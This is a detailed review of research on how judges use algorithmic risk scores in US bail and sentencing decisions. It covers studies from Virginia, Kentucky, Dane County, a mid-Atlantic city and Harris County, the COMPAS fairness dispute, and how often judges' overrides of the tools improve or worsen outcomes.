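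Surveys suggest that many judges never paid much attention to the form. In one that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered its results, and 38 percent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) reports that 29 percent of the judges surveyed were very familiar with the instrument and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Virginia's scoring rules are public, so trade secrecy doesn't explain this unfamiliarity.

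### Leniency toward the young

Some of the judges' departures from the form followed a clear pattern. The published appendix compares offenders who had the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, and who came before the same judge. It also allows for the machine-learning model's prediction, in case judges had noticed a risk that the form missed. The percentages here are converted from its estimates:

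| Characteristic | Sentence compared with otherwise similar offenders |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23 percent shorter |
| Female | 12 percent shorter |
| Married | 8 percent shorter |
| Unemployed | 7 percent shorter |
| Black | 13 percent longer |

The gap is largest for young offenders, and it runs directly counter to the instrument. At the time, being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. Stevenson and Slobogin explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that youth makes people less blameworthy but also more likely to reoffend, so it is a reason for both a lighter sentence and a heavier one. A judge who knows that age contributes to the score can weigh the two, but one who doesn't may punish an offender more harshly for being young without realizing it.

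Many Virginia judges seem to have kept their traditional leniency toward young offenders. Relative to older offenders, the instrument raised the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 by about 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by about 12 percent. But in the appendix's simulations of judges who always follow the form, their chance of incarceration rises by 8 to 16 points, depending on what counts as following it.

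This leniency limits what the instrument could have achieved. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so if judges are unwilling to imprison people for being young, much of the score's predictive power goes unused. The leniency also complicates earlier research that counted such decisions as mistakes, because a judge who gives a 20-year-old probation may know that the offender is likely to reoffend. The 13 percent gap for Black offenders is much harder to defend as mercy, and it remains even though the machine-learning model used race as a predictor. An unrecorded difference between the cases could account for some of the gap, but a better estimate of risk is unlikely to explain it.

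### Advice without new information

In most places the score and the recommendation arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kentucky accidentally separated them by adding a recommendation to a score already in use. From March 2011, its pretrial officers used a set of twelve questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A charge picked up while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. The maximum total was 24. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the level but not the number. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The questions, points and levels stayed the same.

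Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to measure the effect of the advice alone. Judges already had the predictions, so the law should have made no difference if predictions were all they cared about. Before the law, they set no money bail in 32 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, such decisions became about 50 percent more common, measured against high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Albright also compared defendants near the line between 13 and 14 points, before and after the law, and found a rise of around 40 percent.

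These figures are too high as estimates of the advice alone, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often, Albright looked at the lower line, between 5 and 6 points. The level changes there from low to moderate but the recommendation does not, so any jump in decisions must come from the level. By comparing the jump before and after the law, Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. With that correction, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. These percentages are relative, so if judges had been lenient in 20 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 26 to 28. Albright gave 50 percent in an earlier draft, and McKay's article repeats it, but the lower range is more credible because it accounts for judges who started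 using the levels only when the law required it.

A further check was limited to people charged with misdemeanors who had no missed court dates, pending cases, convictions or other risk factors. Judges don't need a form to see that such defendants are low-risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too.

Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation reduces a judge's liability, because the legislature takes some of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The evidence also fits other explanations. Some judges may have accepted that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, and some may have taken the easiest option in a hearing that lasted minutes. The comparison shows convincingly that recommendations matter apart from predictions, but not which of these explanations is right.

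An earlier evaluation of the same law, by Megan Stevenson, is much less encouraging. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. Esthappan (2024) reports in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that Stevenson also found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as official support for it waned, fell just as sharply.

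The two Kentucky studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different outcomes. Albright counts decisions to set no money bail, while Stevenson counts people released from jail. If a judge stops requiring bail from a defendant who could have paid it, the judge has become more lenient, but the number of people released stays the same. Albright's study also ends in 2013, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasted.

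### Cover against blame

Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders can only make the guidelines harsher, yet in the working paper the average sentence for rape fell by about 24 percent after the state adopted it. People who scored just above its first cutoff did get sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that low scores gave judges cover for lighter sentences. Several judges told them that they feel more comfortable with a lighter sentence when they can point to a low score as a second opinion. Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether judges had learned that these offenders were less dangerous than they thought, but the instrument ranks offenders against one another and gives no probability of reoffending.

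That explanation must account for the sharp rise in sentences for sexual assault, which Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*. One possible reason for the rise is that the state also began using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape, so judges would have started from a different recommendation.

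Elections provide a better test of whether judges use scores as cover, because they change how much a judge has to fear from blame without changing the instrument. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges running in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. The finding rests on a small number of judges, since only 17 of the 55 in the study were up for reelection in 2017. Across the full set of nearly 39,000 cases, judges released 67 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining.

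The tool gave those judges the same information and the same default all year, but the political risk of being seen to ignore it changed. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, an opponent can use that decision in a campaign advertisement, whereas nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. Judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". In the courtrooms Esthappan observed, most hearings opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, the judge would say "despite" the score and give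 other reasons.

A low score gives cover to a judge who wants to release someone, while a high score makes release riskier for the judge. Esthappan cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges imposed harsher conditions than the scores called for after widely noticed events, such as a violent crime arrest of someone another local judge had released.

The influence of a recommendation also depends on who receives it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement who almost never overrode their tool's advice to detain, and suggests that they may lack the independence that judges have. The differences among judges are also large. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, the judges who most often followed recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those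 who least often did. Age, area and previous job helped predict which judges would follow recommendations, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe.

### What laypeople can show

In laboratory studies, researchers can randomly assign who sees a score, which courts almost never do. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a machine's advice. Green and Chen found the same year that people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still clearly less accurately than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarize both experiments, report that the score in Green and Chen's study reduced false positives for both Black and White defendants, but that its effect differed between the two groups when defendants were high-risk.

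The 7 percent figure understates the machine's influence in cases of disagreement, because it also counts cases where the participant's first guess already agreed with the machine and there was nothing to change. It may also understate the influence on judges, who usually see the score before they decide, because participants had already committed to an answer and may have been reluctant to revise it.

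Experiments with laypeople mainly test the score as information. Participants read a short description of a defendant and often earn money for correct predictions, so they need to care only about accuracy. They don't answer to voters, face a victim, follow a policy or have a view about what a thief deserves. The score's roles as a default and as political cover, which seem to matter a great deal in Kentucky and in election years, are mostly missing. Judges also have far more to read, including police reports and lawyers' arguments, and see the same form every week for years. The experiments can show that ordinary people often fail to make full use of a prediction better than their own. That is a reason to doubt that judges use scores fully as a matter of course, but the effect in court may be much larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

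### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS risk scores. In 2016, ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested there with their later criminal records. Among those who did not go on to offend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Among those who did, White defendants were more often labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same thing for both groups, because Black and White defendants with the same score went on to offend at similar rates.

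Both claims can be true, as a small calculation shows. Take a tool that flags some people as high-risk, and for any one group let

- p be the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- t be the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags;
- v be the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- f be the false positive rate, the share of harmless people whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags t × p × N of them and wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N. Since v is the correct flags divided by all flags, it follows that

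f = t × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

If t and v are the same for two groups, a higher base rate forces the false positive rate up. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, the tool catches 60 percent of reoffenders in both, and 60 percent of the people it flags in both go on to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
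| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40 percent | 120 of 700, or 17 percent |

A harmless member of Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of Group B, although flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend. The designers could cut the share of harmless people flagged in Group A to 17 percent, or 86 people. But if the tool still caught 300 reoffenders there, 78 percent of flagged people in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Group B, so a judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. The tool can flag harmless people at the same rate in both groups and keep the meaning of a flag the same only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool makes no mistakes.

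The calculation does not settle which measure a court should prefer. ProPublica's measure suits a harmless defendant who wants to know his chances of being wrongly labelled, while Northpointe's suits a judge who wants to know how reliable a label is. The calculation also takes the base rates as given, which is questionable because researchers usually count rearrests or convictions. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, the recorded difference between groups may be larger than the real one. A tool could then satisfy Northpointe's measure and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

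Most validation studies use the same kind of measure as Northpointe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial instruments, which found that accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies reported lower accuracy for defendants of color. They point out that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

### The same score for different defendants

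The COMPAS dispute was about whether the tool's risk labels were fair. Judges can add further inequality by responding to the same label differently for different people, even if the tool passes every test of fairness.

On Virginia's risk form, White offenders were 26 percent more likely to be rated low-risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Judges then widened the gap because they were more likely to follow the advice to be lenient when the offender was White, according to an abstract of the Virginia study reproduced by AI Incident Database.

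Stevenson and Doleac found no clear statewide change in racial disparities, although one would expect the form to have widened them. In their published estimate, the form lengthened Black offenders' sentences by about 4 percent relative to White offenders', with a margin of error from 5 percent shorter to 13 percent longer. Virginia's judges already sentenced Black offenders more harshly before the form existed, so it had less room to widen the gap. By contrast, judges had been more lenient with young offenders than the scores implied, and the form raised those offenders' sentences.

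The results are more worrying for the judges who responded most to the form. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac measured each judge's jump at the cutoff and picked out the judges whose jumps were above the median. Among these judges, the instrument raised Black offenders' sentences by about 17 percent and their chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points, both relative to White offenders, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Part of the increase came from Black offenders' higher scores, and part came from judges being more willing to excuse a high score in a White offender. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, and judges who embrace a form may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac treat the result as a warning and don't generalize from it, which seems right. Still, it suggests that the statewide average looked harmless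 partly because so many judges were ignoring the form.

A racial gap can grow even if no individual judge treats Black and White defendants differently. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that Black defendants gained less from Kentucky's 2011 law than White defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Suppose rural judges raise their rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points and city judges raise theirs by 5. If 80 percent of White defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants appear in rural courts, White defendants gain 17 points on average and Black defendants 9.5. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places felt the recommendation gave them less political protection, but crowded courts or local habits could produce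 the same pattern.

Less is known about income. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave practicing judges descriptions of invented cases and found that risk assessment information increased the gap between richer and poorer defendants' sentences, possibly because it brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind. This seems to conflict with the Virginia finding that unemployed offenders received slightly shorter sentences than employed ones with the same score. But the Virginia form then counted unemployment as a risk, so an unemployed offender needed a better record to get the same score. Judges may have noticed the better record or felt sorry for the offender. The form could still have left unemployed offenders worse off overall, because it raised their scores.

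### Automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that the evidence does not support many lawyers' fear that judges will defer to a machine because it looks scientific. Scores have had modest effects at most, and judges often override them. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time, whereas it would have risen if judges had been growing more deferential. In the randomized trial in Dane County, judges' error rates also did not differ significantly with and without the score.

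There is some uncertainty about whether the effect is modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 studies and found that incarceration fell after courts adopted risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of all defendants had been jailed before, 39 percent would be jailed afterward, which is a sizable drop. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the better-designed ones found a much smaller effect. Nearly all of the research comes from the United States and covers only a few instruments, most of them simple point scores, so it can't show how judges would respond to a system that writes fluent reasons for its advice.

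A small average effect does not rule out automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Frequent overrides show that judges don't follow the tool blindly, but not that they weigh it correctly when they agree with it. Virginia's cutoff provides some evidence of the bias. One point on the worksheet is almost no help in predicting whether a person will reoffend, yet at the cutoff it made a difference of 1.75 months. A judge may have had good reason to treat people on either side of the cutoff differently if the judge was following the state's policy on diversion, but not if the judge took the extra point as evidence of their characters.

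Averages can also hide over-reliance in particular conditions, such as the time pressure described by the judges Esthappan interviewed. Their hearings typically last about five minutes, and some judges receive the papers as the clerk calls the case. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, likes to find out why a score is high before deciding whether to agree with it. But when he has run into court without preparing, he goes straight to the number, because "I don't have time to go through all the file". Most of the judges knew that the scores contained errors, but they found them most useful when they had little chance to check them.

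## Whether overriding the score makes decisions better or worse

A judge who often overrides a risk tool may be correcting its mistakes or ignoring good advice, and the override rate alone does not show which. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would have done under the decision the judge rejected, but court records contain only part of that information.

### The outcomes nobody sees

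Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score and the tool recommends releasing them all. The judge releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80, 12 miss court or commit a new offense, a rate of 15 percent. If the jailed defendants were like the others, 3 would have done so too, and the judge jailed 17 people needlessly. But the judge may have jailed those 20 for a reason the score doesn't account for, such as a threat to a witness, and then perhaps 15 of them would have done so. The records are consistent with both possibilities. If the judge had followed the tool every time, anywhere from 12 to 32 of the 100 defendants could have missed court or committed a new offense.

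A judge's decisions determine which cases get a recorded outcome, or "label". Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenient overrides are easier to evaluate than harsh ones because the court can observe what a released defendant does.

Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac did this in their simulations for Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This approach gives a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that judges know nothing useful beyond the score, which is the point in dispute.

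Judges may also have aims that the score ignores. When a researcher's measure of success leaves out such an aim, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the omitted payoff problem. For instance, Virginia judges' leniency toward young offenders looks like poor prediction to anyone who counts only new crimes. The problem is smaller at bail, where the law often requires judges to consider little besides the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

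### What random assignment can recover

If a court shows the score to the judge in a random half of cases, a researcher can measure how the score changes the number of errors, even though the total number of errors stays unknown. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, worked this way. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the procedure. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the number ended in an even digit. Their counts for new crimes show how the method works:

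| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The second row contains the false negatives, and their share was 1.1 percentage points lower when the judge saw the score. The false positives are in the last row, but they can't be counted directly because nobody knows how the people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Defendants were assigned to the columns at random, though, so the share of harmless people should be about the same in both. Every harmless person got either a signature bond or cash bail. The share of defendants who were harmless and got a signature bond was 0.7 points higher with the score shown, so the share who were harmless and got cash bail must have been about 0.7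 points lower. In total, errors fell by about 1.7 points. A simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next.

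Randomly assigning judges solves a different part of the problem because all the judges in a court then receive similar groups of defendants. If one judge releases 98 of every 100, the outcomes of those cases are close to what would happen if the whole group were released. Researchers can use them to estimate what the people jailed by stricter judges would have done if released. Because this design needs only a court that rotates its judges, it can cover many more judges than an experiment can.

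### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data, a slightly updated version of the data behind the table. The judge departed from the recommendation in roughly 30 percent of cases, usually by choosing a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail. Showing the judge the score raised agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points. It did not significantly change the rate of false positives, false negatives or errors overall, nor did it do so among men, women, White defendants or non-White defendants separately.

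Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had decided every case. No cases in the trial were decided that way, so they could only estimate a range. If the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge agreed, the outcome is known. If the judge required cash bail instead, the outcome on a signature bond is unknown, so the researchers considered the best and worst possibilities. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced clearly more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally too uncertain to show which would have produced more.

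Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge clearly did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime by someone on a signature bond. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and many people would choose a much lower one. No ratio the researchers tried favored the PSA. It is therefore fair to conclude that the PSA was harsher than the judge, but concluding that it was less accurate overall requires a particular view of how bad needless bail is.

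The judge did well against the PSA, but the individual overrides may not have been well chosen. When Ben-Michael and colleagues separated the cases by recommendation, they found no clear sign that seeing the score helped the judge decide when to reject it. They also looked for a rule about when to show the score. The best rule they found would show it only for defendants with relatively high scores and a flag for violence, and would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

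The same paper compared the judge with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model was given the facts that go into the PSA and told to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge and produced more false positives. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would do. But a stronger model might not do much better on the same task, because the PSA's inputs cover only a person's age, charge and criminal record. A more informative test would also give a current model the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments.

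### The final report

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, estimated that their interim data contained about 20 percent of the information the trial would eventually provide, because they had 12 of its 30 months of cases and half of the planned two-year follow-up. The one strong effect they found was that bail types and amounts varied less when the judicial officer saw the printout. Greater consistency has some value to defendants even if it doesn't prevent crime.

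The official summary of the full results confirms the main finding. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28 percent of defendants committed a new crime when the score was available and 27 percent when it was not, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

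Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Policy Research found that the same score also performed poorly in a sample of 4,570 cases from Pennington County, South Dakota.

The other explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave well under cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same under either. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented very little crime through bail.

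Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. They acknowledge that they consider only what defendants would do on a signature bond. A judge could therefore become more accurate by this measure without making anyone safer.

The trial may also have understated the effect of using scores every day. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the data Imai and colleagues analyzed came from only one judge, who saw the score in roughly every other case. A judge who wants to treat similar defendants alike might ignore a score that is often missing, or learn its patterns and apply them to cases without a score. Either habit would make decisions with and without scores more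 alike. Raji and Liu show with models and simulations that such habits could distort the results, but they do not establish that this judge had them. A trial that gave some judges scores in all their cases and others in none would reduce the problem, though it would need many judges.

### The earlier benchmark

Much of the case for letting algorithms decide bail comes from a 2018 study of New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if the city had released people in order of predicted risk. Because judges received cases at random, the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to learn about defendants whom stricter judges jailed. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

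In the simulation, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those at 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges in general also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release defendants with an alarming record and a minor charge and to jail those with a clean record and a serious charge.

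The researchers also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges themselves. This suggests that the judges' usual approach was sounder than their departures from it. Such a model keeps a judge's regular pattern and drops the day-to-day variation, most of which seems to have been noise in New York.

Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an estimate that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where those errors occurred clearly improved outcomes, but the results of replacing all their decisions depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

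Both analyses compare judges with an algorithm that was not in use. They suggest how much decisions could have improved, but a judge who sees a prediction and can reject it might achieve most of that improvement or none of it.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses records from a large mid-Atlantic city where officials had built their own risk tool and updated it several times. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Every judge saw the scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and the judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases.

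A strict judge and a lenient tool will disagree even if they rank defendants in the same order, so the researchers had to separate accuracy in predicting misconduct from leniency. They set the tool's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared that judge with a tool that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Both released the same number, so any difference in misconduct between the two groups must come from which defendants were released.

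The tool recommended releasing some people whom judges jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how many of them would have missed court or been arrested again if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of such misconduct among the people that judge released. Several judges released nearly everyone, and the researchers extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that if every defendant had been released, about 14.7 percent would have committed misconduct. They then did the same for defendants below each cutoff. Among the roughly 80 percent whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent.

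At their existing release rates, judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool's. If judges released 830 of 1,000 defendants, about 20 more people would miss court or be arrested. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better.

Nearly 70 percent of judges also did no better than chance. A judge who released 83 percent of defendants by lottery would release a typical mix of people, with an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, give or take about 2 points. The people the city's judges actually released had a rate of 15.9 percent. These figures suggest that the judges on average jailed the safer defendants, only about 9 percent of whom would have misbehaved if released, but the margin of error is enough to raise that 9 percent to around 20. The share of judges who do worse than a lottery is also uncertain,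 and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all of them. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much firmer.

Differing goals probably don't explain why most judges did worse. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might, for example, care more about violence than missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, with 91 percent of judges doing worse on the weighted measure. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who did better on one tended to do better on the other. These checks cannot exclude every private motive, but it would have to be an unusual one to explain so large a gap.

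RAND found similar results when it compared judges who often follow recommendations to release defendants with judges who seldom do. The most compliant judges released far more people, but recidivism was no different between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. If the two groups of defendants were comparable, the extra detention by less compliant judges did not measurably improve safety.

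### What the better judges did

The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, at the same risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so they were not simply deferring to it. Experience, party, gender and a law degree did not predict which judges would do well, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the differences.

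Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in how they used details that appeared in each judge's report but did not affect the score, such as the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The less accurate judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

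The less accurate judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such a case gives almost no information about the next defendants. The more accurate judges hardly changed their release rate.

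The two groups also attached different conditions to release. The less accurate judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. Judges can use bail precisely only if they know what the defendant can afford, and the report did not include that information. The more accurate judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

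To check whether outside information made the difference, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from facts that the tool also used. The two models performed almost identically. The less accurate judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as judges in New York had. The more accurate judges did better than theirs, so they were improving their decisions with information that the tool didn't use.

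This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and the researchers compared the groups on many characteristics. It also does not establish that training could turn one kind of judge into the other. Still, it shows that human discretion can improve on a tool in a real court, which was an open question after the New York simulation.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

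The judge in Dane County appears to make better decisions than the algorithm, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city appear to make worse decisions than theirs. The findings conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly tested whether showing judges a score improves their decisions. Angelova and colleagues had no cases without a score, so they tested whether judges who see one do better than the tool would alone. Both studies can be right, since a judge who mostly disregards a good tool will gain little from seeing its score and will also do worse than the tool.

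They do conflict over the algorithm working alone, and there the studies differ in several ways:

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The PSA, designed for use anywhere in the country | A tool built and updated locally |
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |
| Judges | One, in the interim data | 62 |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention |
| Algorithm's cutoff | The one in the county's own framework | Adjusted to each judge's release rate |
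| Result for judges against the algorithm alone | Fewer false positives, overall accuracy unclear | More misconduct for about 90 percent of judges |

The cutoff probably matters most. Take 100 invented defendants, of whom 30 would offend if released. Here one judge and one tool decide whom to detain:

| | Detained | False positives | False negatives | Offenders among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
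| Judge | 20 | 12 | 22 | 28 percent |
| Tool, with its own cutoff | 40 | 22 | 12 | 20 percent |
| Tool, with the judge's release rate | 20 | 9 | 19 | 24 percent |

With its own strict cutoff, the tool makes nearly twice as many false positives as the judge but the same number of total errors, which resembles the Dane County result. With the cutoff moved so that it detains 20 people, the same tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Dane County's framework often recommended cash bail where the judge did not, so its extra false positives may reflect a harsh local policy as much as bad prediction. The comparison is useful to officials because a county that adopted the framework unchanged would still get the harsh policy, but it is less useful for judging the framework's predictions.

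The tools also differed in accuracy, and overriding a weak one loses very little useful information. The mid-Atlantic tool predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model built from the same facts, while in Dane County the PSA barely separated people who missed court from people who didn't.

The Dane County judge also had more chances to learn something the tool missed. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor.

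Finally, the Dane County trial included only one judge, which is a very small sample. If one judge in ten beats a good tool, the trial could easily have picked one of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared similar bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and found that rulings depended heavily on the magistrate. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Adding more cases to the Dane County trial would make the estimate for its judge more precise, but it would not show how other judges would do.

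The Texas study also suggests why magistrates make unusual decisions. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings did not fit any simple rule that described the rest. When the researchers read a sample of those hearings, every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county or a detail of the case that the records left out. Such decisions look arbitrary in the data, but the magistrate had a reason for them. The study did not check whether those reasons led to better predictions.

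On balance, the mid-Atlantic study is the better guide to how a typical bail judge compares with a decent tool, because it covers many judges and holds the release rate fixed. The Dane County trial gives better evidence of what happens when a court starts showing judges a score, because it randomized who saw the score. Neither found that the average judge using a score does better than both the judge alone and the score alone.

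### From bail to sentencing

Several of these findings probably apply at sentencing too. Judges there also know facts that no risk instrument records, and a shocking case the day before could sway them similarly. A sentencing hearing doesn't obviously make judges better at telling useful details from vivid ones, though they usually have more time and a fuller report.

Misconduct among released defendants is not enough to evaluate sentencing decisions because, as Angelova and colleagues note, sentencing judges may lawfully pursue several objectives at once. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law gives judges deciding pretrial release only the task of limiting misconduct, so they fail if the defendants they release misbehave more than necessary. A sentencing judge with the same record may be achieving another lawful objective.

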